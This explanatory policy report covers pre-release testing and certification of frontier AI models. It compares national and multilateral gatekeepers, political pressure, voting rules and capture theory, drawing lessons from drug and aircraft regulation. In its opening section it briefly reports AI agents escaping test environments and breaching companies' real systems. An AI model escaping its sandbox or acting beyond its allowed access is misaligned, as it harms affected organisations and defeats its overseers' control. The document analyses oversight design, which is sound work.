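# National and multilateral evaluation and certification of frontier AI before release

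## What evaluation and certification before release mean, and who does them now

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time. Most come from a few American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the rest come from China. Pre-release evaluation means testing such a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network unaided, how much it could teach a novice about biological weapons, or how easily a user can get round its refusals. Certification adds a formal finding by a certifying body that a model or its developer meets a stated standard. Legal or commercial consequences, such as permission to sell, depend on that finding.

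Several governments now evaluate frontier models, but very little certification exists. Governments still disagree about who should run the tests and whether a bad result should stop a release. A single country could evaluate and certify models itself and back its decisions with penalties or incentives, or several countries could set up a shared body. Either arrangement creates a gatekeeper, a body whose decision allows, delays or blocks a release. A gatekeeper can let an unsafe model through (a false approval) or hold back a safe one (a false rejection), and officials, companies and foreign states often have their own reasons to prefer one mistake to the other.

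The argument was fairly abstract until 2026. That year models became good enough at hacking to alarm governments, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) reached real computer systems from inside their tests. By May the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to press reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In August, a few weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, the White House settled on voluntary tests of hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). By November, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported dozens of recent escapes from test environments. Those breaches happened during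 testing, so a check on the day of release would not have prevented them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since recommended independent testing throughout training and development as well as at deployment.

### Four steps and one imaginary model

The phrase "testing a model" is used for four jobs that different people could do: measuring what the model can do, judging the measurement against a threshold, deciding whether the model may be released and on what terms, and enforcing that decision if the developer ignores it.

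Suppose a Californian company wants to release a finished model, Heron. Suppose too that Congress has set up a national certifier with rules close to those in the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more.

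The first step is measurement. The company gives testers two versions of Heron, one with its safeguards and one without. This is already common practice in voluntary testing, because the version without safeguards shows what the model can do if they fail. Testers have that version try to take control of a copy of a corporate network, and it succeeds in 14 of 100 attempts. The version with safeguards refuses most of the requests and succeeds twice.

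A certifier then has to judge these results against a standard. Suppose the standard sets the limit at 10%. Heron's 14% is above it, but if the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9% to 22%, so the true rate could be just under the limit. The guarded version, which is the one the public would get, scored 2%. More attempts would narrow the interval but would not settle which version should count. A certifier that requires strong proof of danger before it fails a model will make more false approvals, and one that requires strong proof of safety will make more false rejections. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy add, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that evaluators often leave the uncertainty in their results unreported, and that a certificate from a single date does not work for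 a system that changes afterwards. Heron, for example, might score quite differently six months later with a new set of software tools.

The decision on release is a separate step, and the certifier has options besides approving or refusing. It could clear Heron for a few hundred vetted customers, or hold it until network operators have patched the flaws it exploits. The head of the agency, or a minister above the head, may also weigh things that no tester measured, such as what a delay costs the company, how close a foreign rival is, and whether hospitals need the model to defend themselves. Some of these are fair questions of public policy, but others are a cover for political pressure, meaning influence on a verdict from officials, firms or states for reasons other than the test evidence. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish the two.

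The last step is enforcement. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. If Heron's maker released the model anyway, the government would seek whatever penalties the law provided. But the bill also lets a developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. An agency with too few testers would then in effect approve models by missing deadlines, and a government that wanted to be lenient with developers could largely do so by cutting the agency's budget.

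If Heron goes instead to a body that twelve countries run together, each step changes. The body can measure the model only if it can get access to it. Heron sits on American servers, and the United States is its host state, the country with legal power over the developer, so it can refuse that access. Britain faced this problem in the autumn of 2026. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until US authorities had cleared them, and then changed its mind.

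Even if the twelve get access and find the same 14%, they still need a common pass/fail threshold and a voting rule. If failing a model requires unanimity, one government friendly to the company can save Heron, whereas a unanimity requirement for passing would let one government with a competing company block it. Majority voting weakens both vetoes, but some members will have to accept verdicts they voted against.

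Each member government would probably decide on release for its own territory. The shared body would only publish a finding, unless the members had given it the power to decide. Heron could then be on sale in Texas but not in Toronto. The members would also handle enforcement, since an international body has no police. They can fine the company or shut it out of their markets, which is a serious penalty if those markets are large, but they cannot make an American company stop running Heron in America. If the company publishes Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, a sales ban in twelve countries achieves little.

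### Splitting the steps between institutions

One institution need not do all four jobs, though governments sometimes combine them. Under Executive Order 14409, which set up the American voluntary review in June 2026, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" (one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold) and decides whether a given model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres are funded by government contracts and take no money from developers. Using them would add time, but Liu thinks the delay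 is manageable because they already have cleared staff and secure facilities. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework it finalised in August, which leaves outsiders with little information about how the review works.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work earlier in the process, by source of funding. They want neutral funders to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", without industry money. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Evaluation would be a third function, structurally and financially separate from both. They worry about the precedent of credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. A similar arrangement is the norm in AI today. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need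 An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors that companies pick.

Governments can choose between national and multilateral control separately for measurement, judgment, the release decision and enforcement. A multilateral body could measure Heron and judge the result while the United States kept the decision and the enforcement. Or an American agency could do the measuring and let foreign experts check its work. A government that would never let foreigners veto a release might still accept foreign help with the testing.

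### Penalties and incentives

Penalties give developers a reason to respect a verdict. A fine comes after the breach, and it works only if it is large compared with what the company earns by ignoring the rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An injunction is a court order to stop, which a judge can issue before the harm is done if the law gives the government grounds to request one. A ban forbids releasing a model or continuing to run one already in use. Newsom's recommendations include a version of this power, an order for immediate shutdown in an emergency.

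With incentives, a company may decline the test, but it gives up a benefit if it does. One such benefit is a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a firm that meets a stated standard. If certification gave Heron's maker a safe harbour, a hospital that lost its records to an attack carried out with Heron's help might have no claim against the company. A false approval could then expose people to harm and also leave them without a remedy. Government contracts are another incentive if agencies buy only certified models. Market access, meaning permission to sell in a country, looks like a reward for taking the test to a foreign firm, but losing it amounts to a ban for a firm whose customers are all in that country.

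A scheme can also move from incentives to penalties over time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that companies submit models to a new American standards body up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

### Kinds of institution

A national body belongs to one government, which funds it and can give it power over every company under its courts' jurisdiction. The same government can cut the body's funding or suddenly replace its leaders. The body's place within the government can also be loosely defined. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the American testing office's staff to report informally to a White House office.

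National bodies can cooperate while each keeps its own powers and remains free to withdraw. They share methods, test models jointly, and may even agree to mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's certificates without repeating the tests.

A supranational body holds powers its member states have transferred to it, and its decisions bind companies directly. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company under the AI Act without any national parliament's approval.

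A treaty organisation has the powers its founding states give it in the treaty, and these usually bind governments, not firms. It could test models itself, and it could also practise jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a country regulates AI adequately instead of certifying each model. Libnanews' *AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for an international authority modelled on drug control. Companies would bring it evidence of a model's benefits and harms before marketing the model, but nobody has created such an authority.

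Governments have so far signed weaker commitments. In November 2026, Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the declaration, the companies accept some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor China has signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

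### Who evaluates frontier models as of December 2026

| Evaluator | Legal power | Access before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | None over developers; works by voluntary agreement | Yes, from five large US developers | No |
| UK AISI, Britain | None over developers; works by voluntary agreement | Yes, while developers and the US government allow it | No |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | AI Act: the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | No routine testing; developers test and report | Yes, within the EU: the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
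| China's regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration | Binding rules on generative AI services for the public | Yes, through security assessment and registration before launch | Yes, for public services in China |
| International network of institutes | None | None of its own; members rely on their national arrangements | No |

CAISI and UK AISI have the best early view of American models but no power to stop their release. The European Commission can stop a model from reaching Europeans but does not routinely test it first. China's regulators review services early and can block them, but only services offered to the public in China, and much of their review concerns political content.

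The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order in late September told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all give the office access to models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the result of this work as "voluntary product improvements", which is a fair summary of the office's authority. As of May, Congress had not passed a law making the office permanent, according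 to Tom's Hardware.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, but no major AI developer is based in Britain. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports a September letter in which the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the new access would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

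In Europe the developer does the routine testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. The Commission can then ask for access and run its own evaluation. Government institutes from several countries formed the international network in November 2024. It compares methods and runs joint exercises, but does not rule on whether a model should be released.

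American states have also begun to build testing programmes. On 10 November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched one at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. In California, one new law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess models for safety, and another, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Mandatory testing and the emergency shutdown order are still recommendations.

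## How political pressure changes a release decision: the theory

Evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI work for governments, and deciding on a release usually requires some judgement beyond their results, which political pressure can influence. Economists and political scientists have written a fair amount about when pressure succeeds and which institutions resist it, though mostly about truckers, juries and company boards.

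### A threshold for approval

The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a gatekeeper has read the test results for Heron, the imaginary Californian model, and believes it is unsafe with probability p. Approving an unsafe model costs L, releasing a safe one brings a gain of B, and rejecting a model counts as zero. The gatekeeper also gets a political payoff, π, from approving. It is positive if a minister wants the model released and negative if the minister wants it stopped. The expected value of approving is

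(1 − p)B − pL + π

and the gatekeeper approves when this is above zero, which means when

p < (B + π) / (L + B).

Let L be 100 and B be 5, so that a false approval does twenty times as much harm as a safe release does good. Without pressure, the gatekeeper approves any model with less than a 4.8% chance of being unsafe. A political payoff of 10 for approving raises that threshold to 14.3%, and a payoff of −4 lowers it to 1.0%. At p = 14%, approving Heron leaves the public worse off by 9.7 on average, but the gatekeeper gains 0.3 on average when the payoff is 10.

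Pressure of this size would not change the verdict on a model that is almost certainly dangerous. If p were 60%, the payoff would have to exceed 58 to do so. Better tests therefore protect against pressure, because they move p towards 0 or 1, where changing the verdict takes a much larger payoff. A minister could exploit a result like Heron's, which left open whether the model was over the limit.

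The payoff can take forms other than a bribe. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews models of revolving doors (regulators who later work for the industry), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. An official at a testing agency might hope for a job at Heron's maker, depend on its engineers to explain the system, or worry about next year's budget. Pressure to reject could come from a rival developer, or from a minister who expects more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Critics often see this bias in drug regulators.

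### Why penalties and incentives attract pressure

Suppose one-twentieth of a verdict's value to the developer reaches the gatekeeper in some form, perhaps through a minister whom the developer has lobbied. If a certificate brings only good publicity, worth 10, the political payoff is 0.5 and the threshold barely moves, to 5.2%. If the law bans uncertified models and approval is worth 200, the payoff is 10 and the threshold is back at 14.3%. The threshold is higher because the verdict is worth more to influence, even though the gatekeeper is as honest as before. A safe harbour or a government contract has the same effect as a penalty, since the developer loses it by failing. Rivals also have more reason to lobby for a rejection.

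The Chicago economist George Stigler made a similar argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Industries try to use the state's power to coerce, which even its mightiest citizens lack. Stigler thought that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of rivals. Such control is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

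Stigler's work on trucks is more relevant to a technical standard such as Heron's 10% limit. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits for trucks, ostensibly to protect roads. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where rail journeys were short and trucks competed most with the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road quality also affected the limits, but commercial interests had helped shape what looked like a purely technical standard. A developer could likewise gain more by influencing the standard once than by lobbying over every model.

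Companies usually have the advantage in such contests. Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one (ProMarket, 2021). Five developers can hire lobbyists, whereas the people whose records Heron might expose do not yet know they would be affected. Large developers may even welcome expensive tests. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that established firms bear the cost of drug-approval rules far more easily than small innovators do.

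Later scholars have qualified the theory. Another ProMarket article lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's paper. The regulation scholars Moss and Carpenter find that capture varies in degree and kind, and they want researchers to study how to prevent it. On their view, a government can attach consequences to a verdict if it also protects the verdict. Nobody has much reason to corrupt a certificate that carries no consequences, but developers can ignore it.

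### One evaluator or three

Adding evaluators is one possible protection. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how individual mistakes combine. If a release needs at least k approvals from n evaluators, and each evaluator independently approves a given kind of model with probability q, the panel approves it with probability

Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

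where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j evaluators out of n. Suppose each evaluator approves 20% of unsafe models and rejects 10% of safe ones. A majority of three then approves an unsafe model with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The table gives the other cases, including those in which somebody has pressed one evaluator always to vote the same way.

| Rule | Unsafe models approved, no pressure | Safe models rejected, no pressure | Unsafe models approved, one evaluator pressed to approve | Safe models rejected, one evaluator pressed to reject |
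|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 36% | 19% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% | 4% | 100% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

Without political pressure, a majority panel approves fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a lone evaluator. Requiring unanimity for approval nearly eliminates approvals of unsafe models but blocks more than a quarter of safe ones. With the losses assumed above, majority voting does less damage overall if fewer than about 11% of submitted models are unsafe, and unanimity does less if the share is higher. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more agreement when the projects it reviews are worse.

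Unanimity protects well against pressure to approve, since the other two evaluators can still refuse. It gives no protection against pressure to reject, because one captive evaluator can block any release. A country with leading developers would therefore have good reason to resist a unanimity rule if some other members wanted to hold those developers back. Majority voting gives moderate protection in both directions.

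The last row matters for mutual recognition, because if a certificate from any of three countries is accepted in all three, Heron's maker can go to whichever certifier will pass the model. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation in which one approval is enough a polyarchy. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they thought the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour strict hierarchies. That conclusion does not apply when a false approval causes twenty times the loss of a false rejection. If one model in ten is unsafe, the average loss per model is 4.9 when any approval is enough, and 1.3 when all three must approve.

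The table also assumes that evaluators vote according to their own tests, but under unanimity they might not. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that strategic voting can make unanimous juries worse at avoiding wrongful convictions. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe and Heron has failed one evaluator's test. That evaluator's vote matters only if the other two approve. If both approve based on their own results, the chance that Heron is unsafe is 4.2%, even counting her failed test. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so she approves. If her colleagues reason the same way, their approvals become less informative and the false approval rate rises above the 0.8% in the table. The evaluators could avoid much of this by pooling their test results before voting.

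### The price of a panel

A panel can be cheaper to corrupt than a single official. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, gives the example of three neighbours voting on whether to sell a shared green to a property developer at a price that would leave each of them worse off. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour is then a penny better off voting yes, whether or not their vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer owes only three pennies, whereas a sole owner would have demanded full compensation.

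The method works under any majority rule short of unanimity. A host state that wanted Heron approved could promise each panel member a small trade concession for its vote, or a large one if that vote proved decisive. The state would need to observe the votes, make its promises believable, and deal with members who cared only about the outcome. Members who feared punishment at home for voting the wrong way would require larger concessions.

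*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that a panel can be cheap to bribe even when the buyer cannot make promises that depend on how the other members vote. In its example, three members each privately dislike a proposal by some amount between 0 and 1, and a buyer wants to be certain of a majority. Buying two members costs 2 in total. Buying all three costs only about 0.9, because members who expect the others to accept think their own votes matter less, and so take smaller bribes. A lone decider would cost 1. If the vote had to be unanimous, every vote would be decisive and the total would rise to 3. So the majority panel's advantage in the table holds against someone who can pressure only one member, but may disappear against someone rich enough to bribe them all.

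### When one state can press everybody

A state that can control all three evaluators' decisions can get every unsafe model approved or every safe one rejected, under any voting rule. If there is a 10% chance that somebody has pressured the whole panel into approving, the share of unsafe models approved under unanimity rises from 0.8% to 10.7%. The panel still does better than a lone evaluator with the same chance of being pressured, which would approve 28%, but pressure causes most of the panel's remaining false approvals.

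Political pressure also makes unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. It argues that the rule made sense for a court that a ruler might control, because a controlled court convicts unanimously whatever the facts, so a single dissent suggests that the judges were free. On Heron's panel, three independent approvals are about 91 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If there is a 10% chance that the whole panel is under pressure, the ratio falls to 7. Once that chance passes about 32%, a two-to-one approval is better evidence of safety than a unanimous one.

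A frontier developer's host state can put pressure on a whole panel of evaluators in several ways. It can threaten tariffs, withhold intelligence from allies, or control access to the models, as Washington did when it temporarily blocked British testing in 2026. Honest evaluators can also fail together without any pressure, so a report endorsed by three countries is worth little if one laboratory produced all the data. If all three evaluators share one flawed test in half of cases, and so reach the same verdict in those cases, the rate of false approvals when approval must be unanimous rises from 0.8% to 10.4%.

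The three evaluators could also come from the same country. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. The United States could give Heron to a national laboratory, the NSA and a private evaluator, and require two of them to agree. However, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that having two regulators can reduce efficiency as well as the extra profit a firm makes from knowing more than they do. A domestic panel would probably work well against a developer's lobbying but not against a president who could threaten all three evaluators.

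### Delegation as a form of self-restraint

A government may sincerely want the 4.8% threshold in a quiet year and still know that it will want a looser one when a national champion's model is assessed at 8% a month before an election. The usual answer is to delegate the decision to an independent agency, whose officials have fixed terms and a protected budget and so gain less by pleasing a minister. This brings π closer to zero. Dewan traces the idea to the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that fixed rules can achieve results that case-by-case discretion cannot.

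An agency has little independence if a president can dismiss its head at will or severely cut its budget. An independent agency, however, may follow its own preferences or those of the industry it deals with every day. Governments guard against this through appointments, budgets and reporting duties, but they can also use these to apply political pressure.

Governments can take delegation further by giving testing to an international organisation. No single member can rewrite the organisation's standard or replace its director without support from others, so a tester who fails a popular American model has less to fear from an American president. But a state that pays much of the budget, or could leave, may get its way without winning a vote, as critics have long said of American influence at the IMF. An American threat to leave would be very effective, because a testing body that lost access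 to American models would have little left to test.

Delegation also puts more steps between voters and the release decision. Voters choose a government, which sends a delegate, who helps choose a director, who hires the testers. These steps make it harder both for politicians to order a bad verdict and for voters to correct one.

### The case for national bodies

Supporters of national control can first argue that it makes officials accountable. If Heron passes and then disables hospitals, Americans know which government approved it, and Congress can question the officials. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, describe a more routine check. A regulator may side with the industry, but watchdog groups can use a public hearing to try to change the proposed rule. They can do this only if they have enough information to object, and the White House had still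 not published its testing framework in September 2026.

National accountability also leaves out the interests of foreigners. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of harm from a false approval would fall on Americans, who would receive 4 of the 5 units of benefit from a safe release. An American gatekeeper who faithfully served American voters would approve a model with up to a 9.1% chance of being dangerous. A gatekeeper who served everyone else would accept at most 1.6%. The two would disagree even without improper pressure, because they represent different people. Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members of a committee want the same thing, but a multilateral panel would have to settle this disagreement as well as any dispute about the evidence.

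Secrecy is a more practical concern. Testing for cyber or biological dangers can require classified knowledge, and every additional country involved adds people who could leak it or steal the model's weights. Foreign evaluators could work inside the host state's secure facilities and take away only their findings. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the host would still control the building, the equipment and the evaluators' visas.

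A national body's speed advantage over a multilateral one is smaller than it looks. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members evaluate at the same time causes less delay than a hierarchy whose levels evaluate one after another. Twelve countries could test Heron in parallel. Discussing the results is slower. The briefings take twelve units of time if each country briefs all the others at once, and 132 if each briefs the others separately. A shared report and a fixed deadline would help, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval.

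Enforcement is the strongest argument for national bodies, because no voting rule in a multilateral body gives other countries power over a model running in Texas. The host country could pass a law making the multilateral body's verdicts enforceable in its courts, but it could also repeal that law.

### The case against multilateral bodies

Critics of multilateral bodies worry about vetoes, and the table supports that concern. Under unanimity, one hostile member can block every safe model. Majority voting cuts the blocked share to 19% but approves more unsafe models. A panel could also let a single objection trigger another round of tests instead of a refusal, so that a member acting in bad faith could delay a model but not stop it.

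Vote trading is harder to prevent, because governments have far more to trade than companies do. A delegate might pass Heron in return for help with a fishing dispute, and nothing in the test report would show it. Appointing scientists for single fixed terms, instead of diplomats who take instructions, would make such bargains harder. It is less obvious whether the scientists should vote in public. Secret ballots prevent anyone who bargains for a vote from checking how it was cast, but public ones let people at home punish a bad vote. Dal Bó's analysis favours secrecy when members care mainly about the outcome, and publicity when they care more about how others see their own votes, so scientists with reputations to protect should probably vote in public.

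Sharing a decision also divides the blame for it. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the more important a decision is, the more people have to approve it, and the less each one matters. If each of three members expects only a third of the blame for a false approval but full credit at home for a safe release, each will approve a release with up to a 13% chance of danger, instead of 4.8%. This distorts the decision nearly as much as the political payoff of 10 did. The best remedy is probably to publish each evaluator's finding under the evaluator's name, along with a record of how its past verdicts turned out.

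### Where the theory needs data

Much of this depends on numbers that nobody has for frontier models. The choice between majority voting and unanimity depended on whether more than about 11% of models are unsafe, and the 20% and 10% error rates were invented. Estimating the real error rates would require giving evaluators a mix of safe models and models with planted dangerous capabilities, then counting the mistakes. Comparing which models each evaluator missed would also show how independent the evaluators are.

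*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three or six people under different voting rules. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict against their own evidence, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, but the groups' verdicts differed from what the theory predicts.

Political pressure is even harder to measure, since the people who apply it have little reason to keep records. Wallach, reviewing a book edited by Carpenter and Moss, reports their complaint that most accusations of capture come without any serious attempt to prove cause and effect. Their definition requires that regulation serve the industry "consistently or repeatedly", so an agency that approved one dangerous model under pressure but otherwise behaved well would not count as captured, however much damage the model did.

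## Evidence from medicines, aircraft, lending, weapons inspection and IT security

Other industries have had gatekeepers for decades, and researchers can measure how pressure has affected some of them. American drug reviewers work to deadlines, so researchers can compare the approvals they gave just before a deadline with the rest. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) records of its loan terms show which borrowers got easier ones. Frontier AI changes faster than any of these fields, and its testers agree on less. A pill's chemistry stays the same for decades and engineers largely agree on how to test a wing, but AI developers replace their models every few months and there is no settled way to measure them.

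### Medicines and the review clock

In 1992 Congress pushed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review drugs faster. Drug companies began paying fees towards the reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By 2008 it was promising decisions on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and that no law obliges the FDA to meet the deadlines.

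In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Among drugs submitted since 1993, they compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline approvals, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

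FDA officials wrote to the journal to dispute the data. The pattern may also arise because reviewers settle the easy cases early and leave the hard ones to the end, and hard cases would have more safety problems on any timetable. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues examined a wider set of safety problems and again found more of them among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines were cutting short the last stage of discussion, which makes the difficulty of the cases a less convincing explanation but does not rule it out.

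The Gottheimer bill would set a much stricter deadline for AI reviewers than FDA drug reviewers face, because a developer could release its model if the NSA missed the deadline. The FDA's deadlines are only targets, and a drug stays off the market if reviewers miss one. Drug reviewers also start with years of clinical trial data, whereas the NSA would have at most 60 days to produce much of its evidence. A deadline does protect developers from an agency that would block a model by never deciding. Developers could have that protection at less risk if a missed deadline sent the case to a second reviewer instead of allowing release.

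The FDA's handling of hydroxychloroquine is closer to what most people mean by political pressure. In March 2020 President Trump began promoting the malaria drug as a treatment for covid, when the evidence came from laboratory work and a few small, weak studies. On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency authorisation that let doctors give stockpiled supplies to hospital patients who could not join a trial. The legal standard for such an authorisation is far lower than for ordinary approval. The agency need only reasonably believe that a product may work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that had formally asked for the authorisation, later filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that political appointees had pressed for wide access to the drug and had removed him from his post for resisting. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, denied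 that pressure from the president had decided the matter.

In early June a British trial with more than 4,600 patients found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 15 June, eleven weeks after issuing it, citing both its lack of benefit and the risk of heart problems. As the theory predicts, pressure could most easily influence the decision while there was little evidence.

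The British researchers could give a cheap generic drug to British patients without American permission, but foreign testers in practice need that permission to examine an unreleased model on American servers. An AI equivalent of the British trial could therefore come too late or never start. Revoking an approval would also achieve little once the developer had published the weights.

### Aircraft and the other countries' right to say no

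The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft has long certified the design, and other countries accept that certificate after limited checks of their own. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that one authority's mistake can affect aircraft in service around the world, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the checking. Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, so its managers had strong reasons to keep the certification simple. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. A committee of the House of Representatives published that figure in 2020, along with cases in which FAA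 managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers.

The MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Late in development, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 people on the first and 157 on the second.

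After the second crash, on 10 March, foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA, which had certified it. China and Indonesia did so on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on the 12th. That day the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump to vouch for the aircraft. Canada acted on the 13th, citing new satellite data that linked the two crashes, and the United States followed a few hours later. China was in a trade war with the United States at the time and may have welcomed the chance to act first. Its decision was still right, which shows why a regulator's decision should not be judged only by whose interests it served.

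Foreign regulators could check the FAA because they kept legal power over their own airspace. A country that accepts foreign certificates for AI models could likewise keep the power to block local access to a model on an American company's servers. But it would need a reason to use that power. Aviation regulators had an unusually clear reason after two new aircraft crashed in similar ways within five months. A model that makes hacking somewhat easier might not leave such obvious evidence, especially if the victims never learn which tool the attackers used.

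The FAA then invited experts from nine other aviation authorities, including China's and the European Union's, to review how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired the group. Its October 2019 report found that nobody had properly assessed MCAS as a complete function, and it found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised staff. The group could only advise, but China and the United States worked on it together during a trade war. Such cooperation may be easier among technical reviewers who only advise than on a panel whose votes decide the outcome.

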